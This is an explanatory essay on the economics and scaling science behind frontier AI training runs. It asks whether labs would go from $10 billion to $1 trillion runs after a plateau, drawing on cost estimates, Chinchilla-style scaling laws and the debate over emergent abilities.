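# Would AI labs scale training runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion if smaller runs had plateaued?

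## What is the question, and how far is a $10 billion run from a $1 trillion one?

In a training run, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google makes an AI model by processing huge amounts of text and other data, which for the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost at about $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Those figures come from the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data used in AI. The largest runs now cost around $500 million, and many forecasts assume that developers will keep paying for larger ones.

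Suppose AI labs had worked their way up to training runs of about $10 billion (10¹⁰ dollars) and found that larger runs no longer brought clear gains. The question is whether any of them would then spend about $1 trillion (10¹² dollars) on a single run. That would be a hundredfold increase, or two orders of magnitude. By comparison, GPT-3 cost about 40 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 20 times as much as GPT-3.

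The plateau is hypothetical. Published estimates put no training run so far at $10 billion, and models have kept improving. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts judged general-purpose systems substantially more capable than a year before. But the report also presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 as plausible, including one in which progress stops soon after 2025. Diminishing returns from larger runs are one possible cause.

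Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for successful outputs, such as correct solutions. Inference is using the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

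A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its size, data and compute. The reducible loss is the part of that error that more compute and data can remove. A plateau is a range of spending over which larger runs bring little further gain, and the kind of gain has to be specified each time: lower loss, higher benchmark scores, more usefulness or more revenue. Customers don't pay for lower loss itself, so loss can keep falling while revenue stays flat. A lab might still try to cross a plateau in the hope of reaching a threshold capability, an ability that is nearly absent below some level of compute or loss and present above it. It could instead wait and count on algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach a given result with less compute.

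### Why forecasts depend on the answer

The best-known forecasts of advanced AI run on compute. Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 goes by the name "biological anchors" because it compares the compute that AI might need with brains and with evolution. *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI), sums up the method. Ask how much compute it would take to build AI that transforms the economy, ask when somebody will have that much, and treat better algorithms as a discount on the amount. The supply side is a product of two terms:

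training compute = dollars spent on the run × operations per dollar

The amount of computation in a training run depends on how many operations chips can perform per dollar and how many dollars a board will approve. A model like Cotra's therefore has to include an assumption about willingness to spend, and any date it gives depends on that assumption.

If a forecast assumes a $1 trillion run but spending stays at $10 billion, cheaper compute and better algorithms must make up the missing factor of 100. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the economics of AI compute, uses an Epoch AI estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. At that rate, a $10 billion run would take nearly 14 years to match what $1 trillion would have bought at the start. Algorithmic progress shortens the wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a central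 estimate of threefold a year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. Threefold progress combined with cheaper compute would close the gap in a little over three years. This is optimistic because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate on a frozen budget. In an essay on the lead times of large computing projects, Epoch AI expects that labs with less compute would run fewer or smaller experiments and so find new methods more slowly.

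The 2023 dialogue partly concerns the same point, which it calls "compute overhang", the room to scale up AI just by spending more on compute that is readily available. Cotra said companies had been training on "chump change" and were starting to spend much more. She thought that within three or four years people would be talking about spending tens of billions on a training run, and she put about 25% on AI being able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs by then. After that she expected progress to slow, because each further step would need new data centres, new chip factories and new makers of factory equipment. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come before the overhang ran out. His median date for AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs was 4 years away and Cotra's was 13, and much of that gap remained unexplained. Oliver Habryka, who moderated,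 suggested that the overhang makes forecasts diverge, because either spending more on available compute is enough and the date is near, or it isn't and the date is far off, with less probability in between.

Erdil, whose median was 40 years, described a scenario in which labs keep scaling to runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP over five to ten years and then hit supply limits. He did not expect even 10³⁰ FLOP to produce AI that could replace people at most tasks.

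In these accounts, cheap scaling ends when the easy supply runs out. A plateau would end it sooner, because buyers would lose interest while chips were still available. Kokotajlo came close to saying this when he conceded that labs had been slower than he expected, and that the bottleneck over the next five years might be tedious engineering and the labs' own conviction more than compute.

### A trillion dollars of what?

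"A trillion-dollar training run" can mean at least three things. The smallest sum is the price of the computing time that one run uses. The cost of the whole training system, including chips, buildings, power and networking, is far larger. The third is a lab's yearly bill for all its research compute, which covers experiments, failed attempts and side projects as well as final runs.

In 2025, Nesov estimated how the cost of a training run relates to the cost of the system it runs on. He put the final pretraining run for the largest models of the day, GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, at about $500 million. That figure values three to four months on the machines at the lowest price at which their owner breaks even. A cloud provider would charge substantially more and could not supply nearly enough chips, so the lab has to raise the money for a new system. The servers and networking cost about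 ten times as much as the run, because they last only about three years before they wear out or newer chips undercut them, and the run takes up roughly a tenth of that time. Buildings, power and cooling add about half as much again, which brings the whole system to about 15 times the cost of the run. For a $500 million run, the company therefore has to raise about $7 billion, of which $4–5 billion is for hardware.

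*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) supports the hardware figure, giving a cost of $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Nesov's estimates for the next size up also fit. They are $40–45 billion in total for a site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and about $3 billion for a training run on it.

Carried upwards, the ratio of 15 gives this:

| | Computing time of one run | Training system |
|---|---|---|
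| Largest runs of 2025 | $500 million | about $7 billion |
| A $10 billion run | $10 billion | about $150 billion |
| A $1 trillion system | about $70 billion | $1 trillion |
| A $1 trillion run | $1 trillion | about $15 trillion |

Going from a $10 billion run to a $1 trillion *system* would make the run seven times larger, while going to a $1 trillion *run* would make it a hundred times larger and require $15 trillion of equipment. From here on, "a $1 trillion run" means a run that uses a trillion dollars of computing time, and "a $1 trillion system" or "cluster" means a trillion dollars' worth of chips and buildings. The cost of computing time is the right figure when a lab that already has its machines is deciding whether one more run is worth it, since it could use those months for other runs or for serving customers. The cost of the system is the right figure when considering who could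 raise the money.

Cotra forecast "tens of billions for a training run" in three or four years, which meant late 2026 or 2027. That figure looks at least ten times too high as the cost of computing time, but it was about right as the cost of the systems, since Abilene alone comes to $40 billion or more.

The figure of 15 assumes runs of three to four months. If a run lasts a year, the same machines deliver more than three times the computing time, so a $1 trillion run would need between $4 trillion and $5 trillion of equipment. Epoch AI, in its work on the longest sensible run, attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a lab that starts later on better chips can overtake one still training on old ones. Epoch thinks the end of this trend could slow the growth of compute after 2027.

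A lab's total spending on research compute is another separate figure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it, a tenth, on the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. That is a little lower than Nesov's figure, which puts $500 million on just one such run. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. This estimate covers only one company in one year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how much went to final runs. If the share was a tenth, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in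 2024, all its final runs in that half-year would have cost about $600 million together.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grows threefold. A lab can therefore spend $10 billion on compute in a quarter without doing a training run anywhere near that size. At the 2024 proportion, a $1 trillion run would come with $9 trillion of other research, which nobody will pay for. Long before runs reached that size, the final run would have to take a much bigger share of the total.

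### What runs cost now, and how fast that grows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, puts current frontier runs at about $500 million for compute alone and the next generation at $1–10 billion. Newer estimates are similar. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data to July 2026 puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's, but it covers only models for which Epoch has published an estimate, so it could be missing a more expensive run. *Sovereign by necessity?*, from August 2026, also puts current models in the hundreds of millions and projects $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, though the projection relies partly on a consultancy's web page. Labs publish almost nothing about these costs, so an estimate of $500 million could easily be off by a factor of two.

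The standard source for the growth rate is Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They spread the purchase price of the chips over the time each run used them, added the cost of energy, and found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Compute has grown faster than cost, about fivefold a year, because chips got cheaper per operation.

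These figures cover only part of the cost of developing a model. In Epoch AI's breakdown of development costs for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which includes experiments, hardware accounted for 47–67%, research staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%.

Extending the two rates from $500 million at the beginning of 2026 puts the $10 billion run between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029, and the $1 trillion run between 2032 and late 2034. Even if nothing went wrong, four to five years would separate the two runs. These dates assume the trend continues, but a plateau would remove the reason for it.

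Earlier forecasts had costs rising faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that frontier models in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion to train and the next generation more like $10 billion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses his forecast to support its own table. Two years later, outside estimates have not reached $1 billion. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) allowed for trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade if trends continued, with spending tripling every year. Here "run" does seem to mean a single run. Six triplings from 2024 to 2030 multiply a budget by 729, so to reach $1 trillion a lab would have needed to spend well over $1 billion on a run in 2024. From a more realistic $300 million or so, the same trend gives about $220 billion in 2030.

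### When a trillion-dollar system would come due

Projected costs for systems reach $1 trillion sooner, as expected. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compares the systems of 2024, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $4–5 billion, with the computing equipment at Abilene in 2026, which costs $22–28 billion. That is a 2.35-fold increase per year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has crossed enough capability thresholds by then.

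Nesov's Abilene figure is lower than the $40–45 billion he gave later, apparently because the later one adds about $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. Starting from the higher figure would make all his dates about half a year earlier. The $140 billion system he projects for 2028 could support runs costing $9 billion if that sum covers everything, or $14 billion if it covers only hardware, so it is roughly the system needed for a $10 billion run. The 2030 system could support runs costing $50–77 billion. That is still well short of $1 trillion, yet Nesov doubts anyone could finance the 2030 system without a breakthrough, and a plateau would mean the breakthrough had not come.

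If funding stops growing there, Nesov expects the compute of frontier systems to grow only as fast as chips improve, 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years. Two commenters on the piece also expected a slowdown. One thought his estimate too gloomy, because chip factories would keep expanding even with flat investment, and got about 1.56-fold a year. The other pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even the larger saving would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8.

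Epoch AI reaches a similar date for a broader measure, all the compute available to a lab. It put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's best guess is around 2035, because bigger projects take longer to finish. A lab can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in investment adds around a year between the decision and the product.

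That delay matters because Epoch expects investors to scale up in steps. Overestimating the returns on a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous, so they would scale tenfold, put the result on the market, and check the returns before deciding whether to go further. On that view, a lab at a $10 billion plateau would first decide on a $100 billion run, and would consider a $1 trillion run only if that one went well. Epoch acknowledges that lead times can shrink, as when Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but doubts that they can shrink enough. The slowdown also reaches training later than other uses of compute, because a lab can take compute from those uses to keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

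Power, chips and data could also limit training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the largest runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts of power and thinks that the United States is building enough capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Abilene needs 1.2 gigawatts. At its cost per gigawatt, the system for a $10 billion run would draw about 4 gigawatts, and $15 trillion of equipment would draw over 400. Chips look adequate for longer. The report considers it possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, or about 2×10³⁰ FLOP, if investment holds up. A $1 trillion run at the prices Nesov expects in 2028 would use about 5×10³⁰ FLOP. Text could run short first, even for a $10 billion run. Models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Nesov calculates that a model trained on his 2028 system, with the sparse design that many labs now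 favour, would ideally train on 1,400 trillion of them. Recent open models used 36 to 40 trillion. Labs can repeat text about five times with little harm and up to 15 times with some benefit, so repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might work, though he thinks "probably not that well" and expects the compute to go to video or other uses.

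## What does a larger run buy, and what would count as a plateau?

One result of a larger pretraining run is a lower loss, which the lab can measure before anyone asks the model a question. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%.

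Labs can forecast the loss before they spend the money, because it falls with scale along a smooth curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

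L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula applies when the quantity in it is the only bottleneck. The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as each quantity grows, and they are small. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3.5%. Halving the loss would take a million times as much compute. These curves are straight lines on graphs with logarithmic axes, so the loss seems to fall steadily, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls this impression deceptive. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

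Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and built that flattening into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know the next word of a text for certain. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. A and B are fitted constants, and the published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

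The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's results imply a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's imply increasing both by the same factor. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the difference to how Kaplan's team ran its experiments. Kaplan's team had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made shorter training look worse than it was, and many of its models were tiny. To test their own answer, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

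### A hundred times the compute

At constant prices, going from a $10 billion run to a $1 trillion run gives a lab 100 times the compute to divide between a larger model and more text. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so for any budget there is a best split. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, substitutes that split into the formula and gets a law in compute alone:

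L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

K is another constant. With the published exponents, κ is 0.154, and 100 to the power of −0.154 is 0.49, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. The lab would use that increase to train a model about 8 times as large on about 12 times as much text.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses nearly the same curve, with C in FLOP, κ = 0.155, K = 1,070 and a floor of 1.7. At the prices Nesov expects in 2028, a $10 billion run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On this curve, its loss would be 1.738, and a $1 trillion run's would be 1.719. The loss above the floor would halve, from 0.038 to 0.019, but total loss would fall by about 1%. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 17.6% to 17.9%.

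That trade may be better than it looks, because a tiny difference in average loss can go with a large difference in what a model can do. The average covers all text, so it can obscure a large gain on a few tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Only a small set of tokens depends on it, but a model has to learn the rules to predict them.

The calculation also extrapolates the law far beyond its evidence, since a $10 billion run would use nearly 90,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla did. Later papers have also revised the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on a different collection of web text and got an ideal size of 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, compared with 40 billion from the original formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data to refit the formula. *Evaluating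 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) treats the two exponents as approximately equal, which keeps the best ratio of text to parameters nearly constant at every budget. These revisions don't change the hundredfold example much. The reducible loss would fall to 46% of its starting value if both exponents were 0.34, and to 52% if both were 0.28.

Extrapolating far beyond the fitted runs is a more serious problem than pinning down the exact exponents. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the Chinchilla experiments well when it is fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because slopes differ between experimental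 regimes. The law also covers only pretraining. Lu expects similar regularities in RL and inference, but says the field hasn't agreed on a formula for them.

### What the years in between add

At recent growth rates, a lab would need four to five years to go from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and each dollar would buy more by then. Gundlach and colleagues use rates close to the earlier estimates, with yearly gains of 1.4-fold from hardware and 2.8-fold from algorithms. Over five years, these gains compound to about 925-fold. Combined with the hundredfold increase in spending, that is equivalent to more than 90,000 times the compute, which would reduce the reducible loss to about 17% of its starting value.

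The hardware rate may be a little too high. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines, performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. That works out to only 1.26 times as much performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the reducible loss would end at 19%, so the choice of rate makes little difference.

But a lab that kept its runs at $10 billion would also get the cheaper chips and better algorithms. After five years, its reducible loss would be down to 35% of the original level without any increase in budget. The lab with the $1 trillion run would still have about half that much reducible loss, but the gap between the two labs would be 18% of the original level, compared with 51% if the jump had been immediate.

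This applies the main argument of *Meek Models* to two very rich labs. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. With the paper's numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers' models widens until a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, then shrinks towards zero. *Meek Models* concludes that even companies with exponentially growing budgets will eventually have little advantage in capabilities.

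Their own data only partly support this. The best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come remarkably close to the best at any price. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for RL and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that no human text contains.

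The assumption that everyone shares the same algorithms favours the lab that stops scaling, perhaps by a lot. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three *Meek Models* authors, concede in their sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that leading companies may keep their discoveries secret. They also cite work showing that much algorithmic progress helps large runs more than small ones. Without that assumption, the lab that stops scaling might end up well above 35%.

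Even so, labs can't keep improving their models just by spending more. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute, so halving the reducible loss left after a $1 trillion run would require a run costing about $90 trillion at the same prices. Lu argues that continued scaling therefore requires repeated gains in efficiency.

### When diminishing returns are news

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner suggested that language models had run into severe diminishing returns. He wrote in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that someone who has absorbed ten good economics books won't know ten times as much after reading a hundred more. He pointed to a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI model called Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, had missed its targets.

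Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, answered in the comments, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured the decline in detail and used those measurements to design their models. The rumours mattered because they suggested that something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, he defines "diminishing returns" as results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

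By that definition, a $10 billion run that only halved the reducible loss of a $100 million run would be performing as expected. A lab can also mistake the result of a small increase in compute for a plateau. Gwern noted that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more compute, so a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute might well seem disappointing. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

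He then listed several things the rumours might mean. Perhaps the models had not learned text as well as expected, or they predicted text well but their benchmark scores had stalled, or the scores had risen but users were unimpressed. We can split the first case into a loss that stops falling and one that falls too slowly, and add a case where users are pleased but don't pay more. That makes five kinds of plateau, and each gives a lab spending $10 billion on a run a different reason to go on or stop.

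### When the loss disappoints

In the formula, the loss never stops falling completely, because a power law approaches its floor without reaching it, but running out of text would come close to stopping it. When a lab splits its compute optimally between model size and data, limited data accounts for about 55% of the reducible loss and limited model size for the other 45%. If the lab has no more text and puts 100 times the compute into a larger model, the reducible loss falls only to 64% of its earlier value, and no model, however large, could get it below 55%. A lab in that position should spend on data or on methods that get more out of each token, because a $1 trillion run on the same text would be close to the worst use of the money.

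Models might still be improving even if the loss had gone flat. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* cites evidence that performance on other tasks, such as classification after further training, kept improving as the loss approached its floor. A lab might keep scaling a little longer for that reason, but it would need to see the improvement in smaller runs first.

The plateau closest to Gwern's definition is a loss that still falls, but more slowly than the law predicts. The cause may be bad data or poor tuning, which would cost far less to fix than another hundredfold increase in scale. The forecast may also be wrong, since the formula is unreliable for runs much larger than those used to fit it. If the engineers rule out both explanations, the returns to scale have changed. If κ had dropped to half its old value, a run with 100 times the compute would remove only 30% of the reducible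 loss, and halving that loss would take about 8,000 times the compute. The lab would then have little reason to pay for a larger run unless it could explain the drop and expected to reverse it.

### When test scores flatten

The loss may fall as planned while benchmark scores stop rising. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argues that this is already happening. Shukla fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. On his curve, a model reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Ten times more compute adds about 12 points near 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points near 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. He treats 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and concludes that scale alone won't produce it.

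The fit is weak evidence. Shukla anchors the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which are too few to test its shape. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so the figure for Claude is an estimate. He also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute. In the Chinchilla formula, 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is less than half as large. This mistake makes loss fall too quickly with compute, which tends to compress the curve's rise and flattening into too narrow a range of compute.

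A simpler objection would apply even if the fit were perfect. No model can score more than 100%, so the curve has to flatten whether or not the underlying ability has stopped growing. On Shukla's numbers, the test had little room left for improvement by 10²⁷ FLOP, and a $10 billion run would use about 50 times that much compute. Shukla partly concedes the point when he writes that flattening graphs seem to signal the end of progress "right before the next axis gets invented."

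Fogelson and colleagues turn this objection into mathematics. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and every one of them has to be right. If L now stands for the reducible loss per token, and errors are independent, then:

accuracy = e^(−LT)

When L × T is small, the failure rate is about equal to it, so halving the reducible loss halves the failures. A run about 90 times larger would raise a model's pass rate on a test from 98% to 99%. That one-point gain would halve the bill for a company that pays people to find and repair every failure. Scaling up by the same factor again would halve the remaining failures but add only half a point to the score.

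They call a measure "meek" if the gap between a developer with fast-growing compute and one with slower-growing compute eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, is meek. For a measure without one, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which hardly grows at all. The number of nines in a success rate (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) and the length of the tasks a model can finish are both mighty.

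Chess illustrates the choice between them. Engines can keep getting stronger against each other for a long time, but any cheap phone can already beat a world champion. A better engine therefore helps someone competing against other engines, but not someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues expect some uses of AI to resemble competing against engines and others to resemble beating humans. Their theorems concern the very long run, so even on a meek measure, a leader can pull ahead for years before the gap closes.

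An older forecast shows that a score capped at 100% can be a poor guide to spending. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), published by the research centre CSET, converted OpenAI's scaling curve for GPT-4 on 23 short programming problems into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. On that curve, a $10 million model would solve a problem 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model about 80% and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. Interpolating puts a $10 billion model at about 85%, so spending another $990 billion would raise the success rate by six or seven points.

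By November 2023, a month before the forecast came out, developers had already reached a record 94.4% on this benchmark by adapting GPT-4 for programming, without a larger training run. Lohn reported this himself and calculated that matching it through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. His curve puts a model from today's largest runs, which cost around $500 million, below 80%. The forecast was therefore out of date when it appeared as a prediction of what AI could do at a given cost. Nobody has tested its estimate of what scaling alone would do for GPT-4, because developers never held everything else fixed while scaling up.

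Lohn also thought the growth of training compute was slowing, and he saw early signs that diminishing returns were discouraging developers. The largest runs now cost about five times the $100 million he assumed for GPT-4.

A lab whose scores have flattened should first write a harder test, which costs almost nothing next to a $1 trillion run. If scores on new and difficult tasks are also flat while loss keeps falling, the lab has real evidence that better prediction no longer gives it the abilities it wants. It could still hope for an ability to appear suddenly at a larger scale, but its own results would give it no reason to expect one. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* says that even when researchers extrapolate the loss correctly, nobody is sure how the improvement will change a model's behaviour.

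### When users or customers stop responding

Scores can also rise without users noticing much. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better. For the $10 billion and $1 trillion models above, the observer needs about 140 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, to decide with a 5% chance of error. But that observer sees the exact probabilities that both models assign, whereas a person sees only their answers. If both models answer an easy question correctly, the person has no reason to prefer either.

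Users do notice price and speed. Lohn calculates that, on the Chinchilla trend, spending 100 times more on training produces a model that costs about 10 times more to run. He also found that the smallest version of Meta's original LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the largest on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though both were free. These download figures come from 2023 and leave out the many people who paid for stronger, closed models elsewhere, but they show that plenty of users will take a worse model if it is cheap to run and fits on one chip.

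If users are indifferent to a better model, most of them may not have problems hard enough to need it. A lab that had reached $10 billion runs could still justify a larger one if a smaller group of customers had difficult and valuable work for the model, or if the lab could use it to train smaller, cheaper models. The lab would need to find those uses before spending the money, since the general public's reaction wouldn't reveal them.

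In the last case, users notice and like the improvement, but revenue doesn't rise, perhaps because a rival sells something almost as good for much less. The rival may even train its model on the leader's outputs. Stanford researchers did this with Alpaca, a small model trained on a few hundred dollars' worth of text from ChatGPT. They said the two performed comparably, though others later found that Alpaca had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. But where the best model wins the whole contract, a small lead can be worth a great deal. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure of AI capabilities, because exponential growth in compute can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

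This may be the hardest plateau for a company that depends on investors to scale past, because the run would succeed technically and still lose money. A government that wanted the capability for itself could reasonably decide to fund the run on the same results.

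## Do some capabilities appear only above a certain amount of compute?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear abruptly or grow gradually as training compute increases. If they can appear abruptly, flat results up to $10 billion are weaker evidence of what would happen at $1 trillion, because every model so far could score at chance on a test whether the ability was one run away or a thousand. If abilities grow gradually, a lab should find the beginnings of anything a $1 trillion run could do in the models it already has, and a plateau is much stronger evidence against spending more.

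### Scores that stayed at chance

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted published scores from several families of models against training compute. They call capabilities that appear only above a certain amount of compute "emergent abilities" and stress that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

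The most interesting case for a lab on a plateau is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one at a similar size. Google's PaLM kept the ordinary design and beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. More compute was therefore enough, even though GPT-3's results had been flat and there was a sensible explanation of why scaling might not help. This is only one task, though, and Wei and colleagues counted dozens in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which even the largest PaLM was still at chance.

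### Is the jump in the model or in the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it will get the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time. The model's accuracy per digit may therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

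"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped as the models got larger when only exact answers earned credit, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models succeeded more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect.

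The pattern held in other people's results. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods in BIG-Bench showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model puts the most probability on the right multiple-choice option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it assigned, the jumps disappeared. They also created a sudden "ability" in small image-recognition networks by requiring several correct images in a row. Luck may also play a part, because somebody who looks at enough combinations of task, scoring method and model family will find some that jump. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to 88,000.

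Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, finding that on six of their tasks the loss on the correct answers improved while scores stayed near chance. They still thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since it didn't seem to apply to multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues answered much of that objection by rescoring LaMDA. But they explicitly don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones look like mirages.

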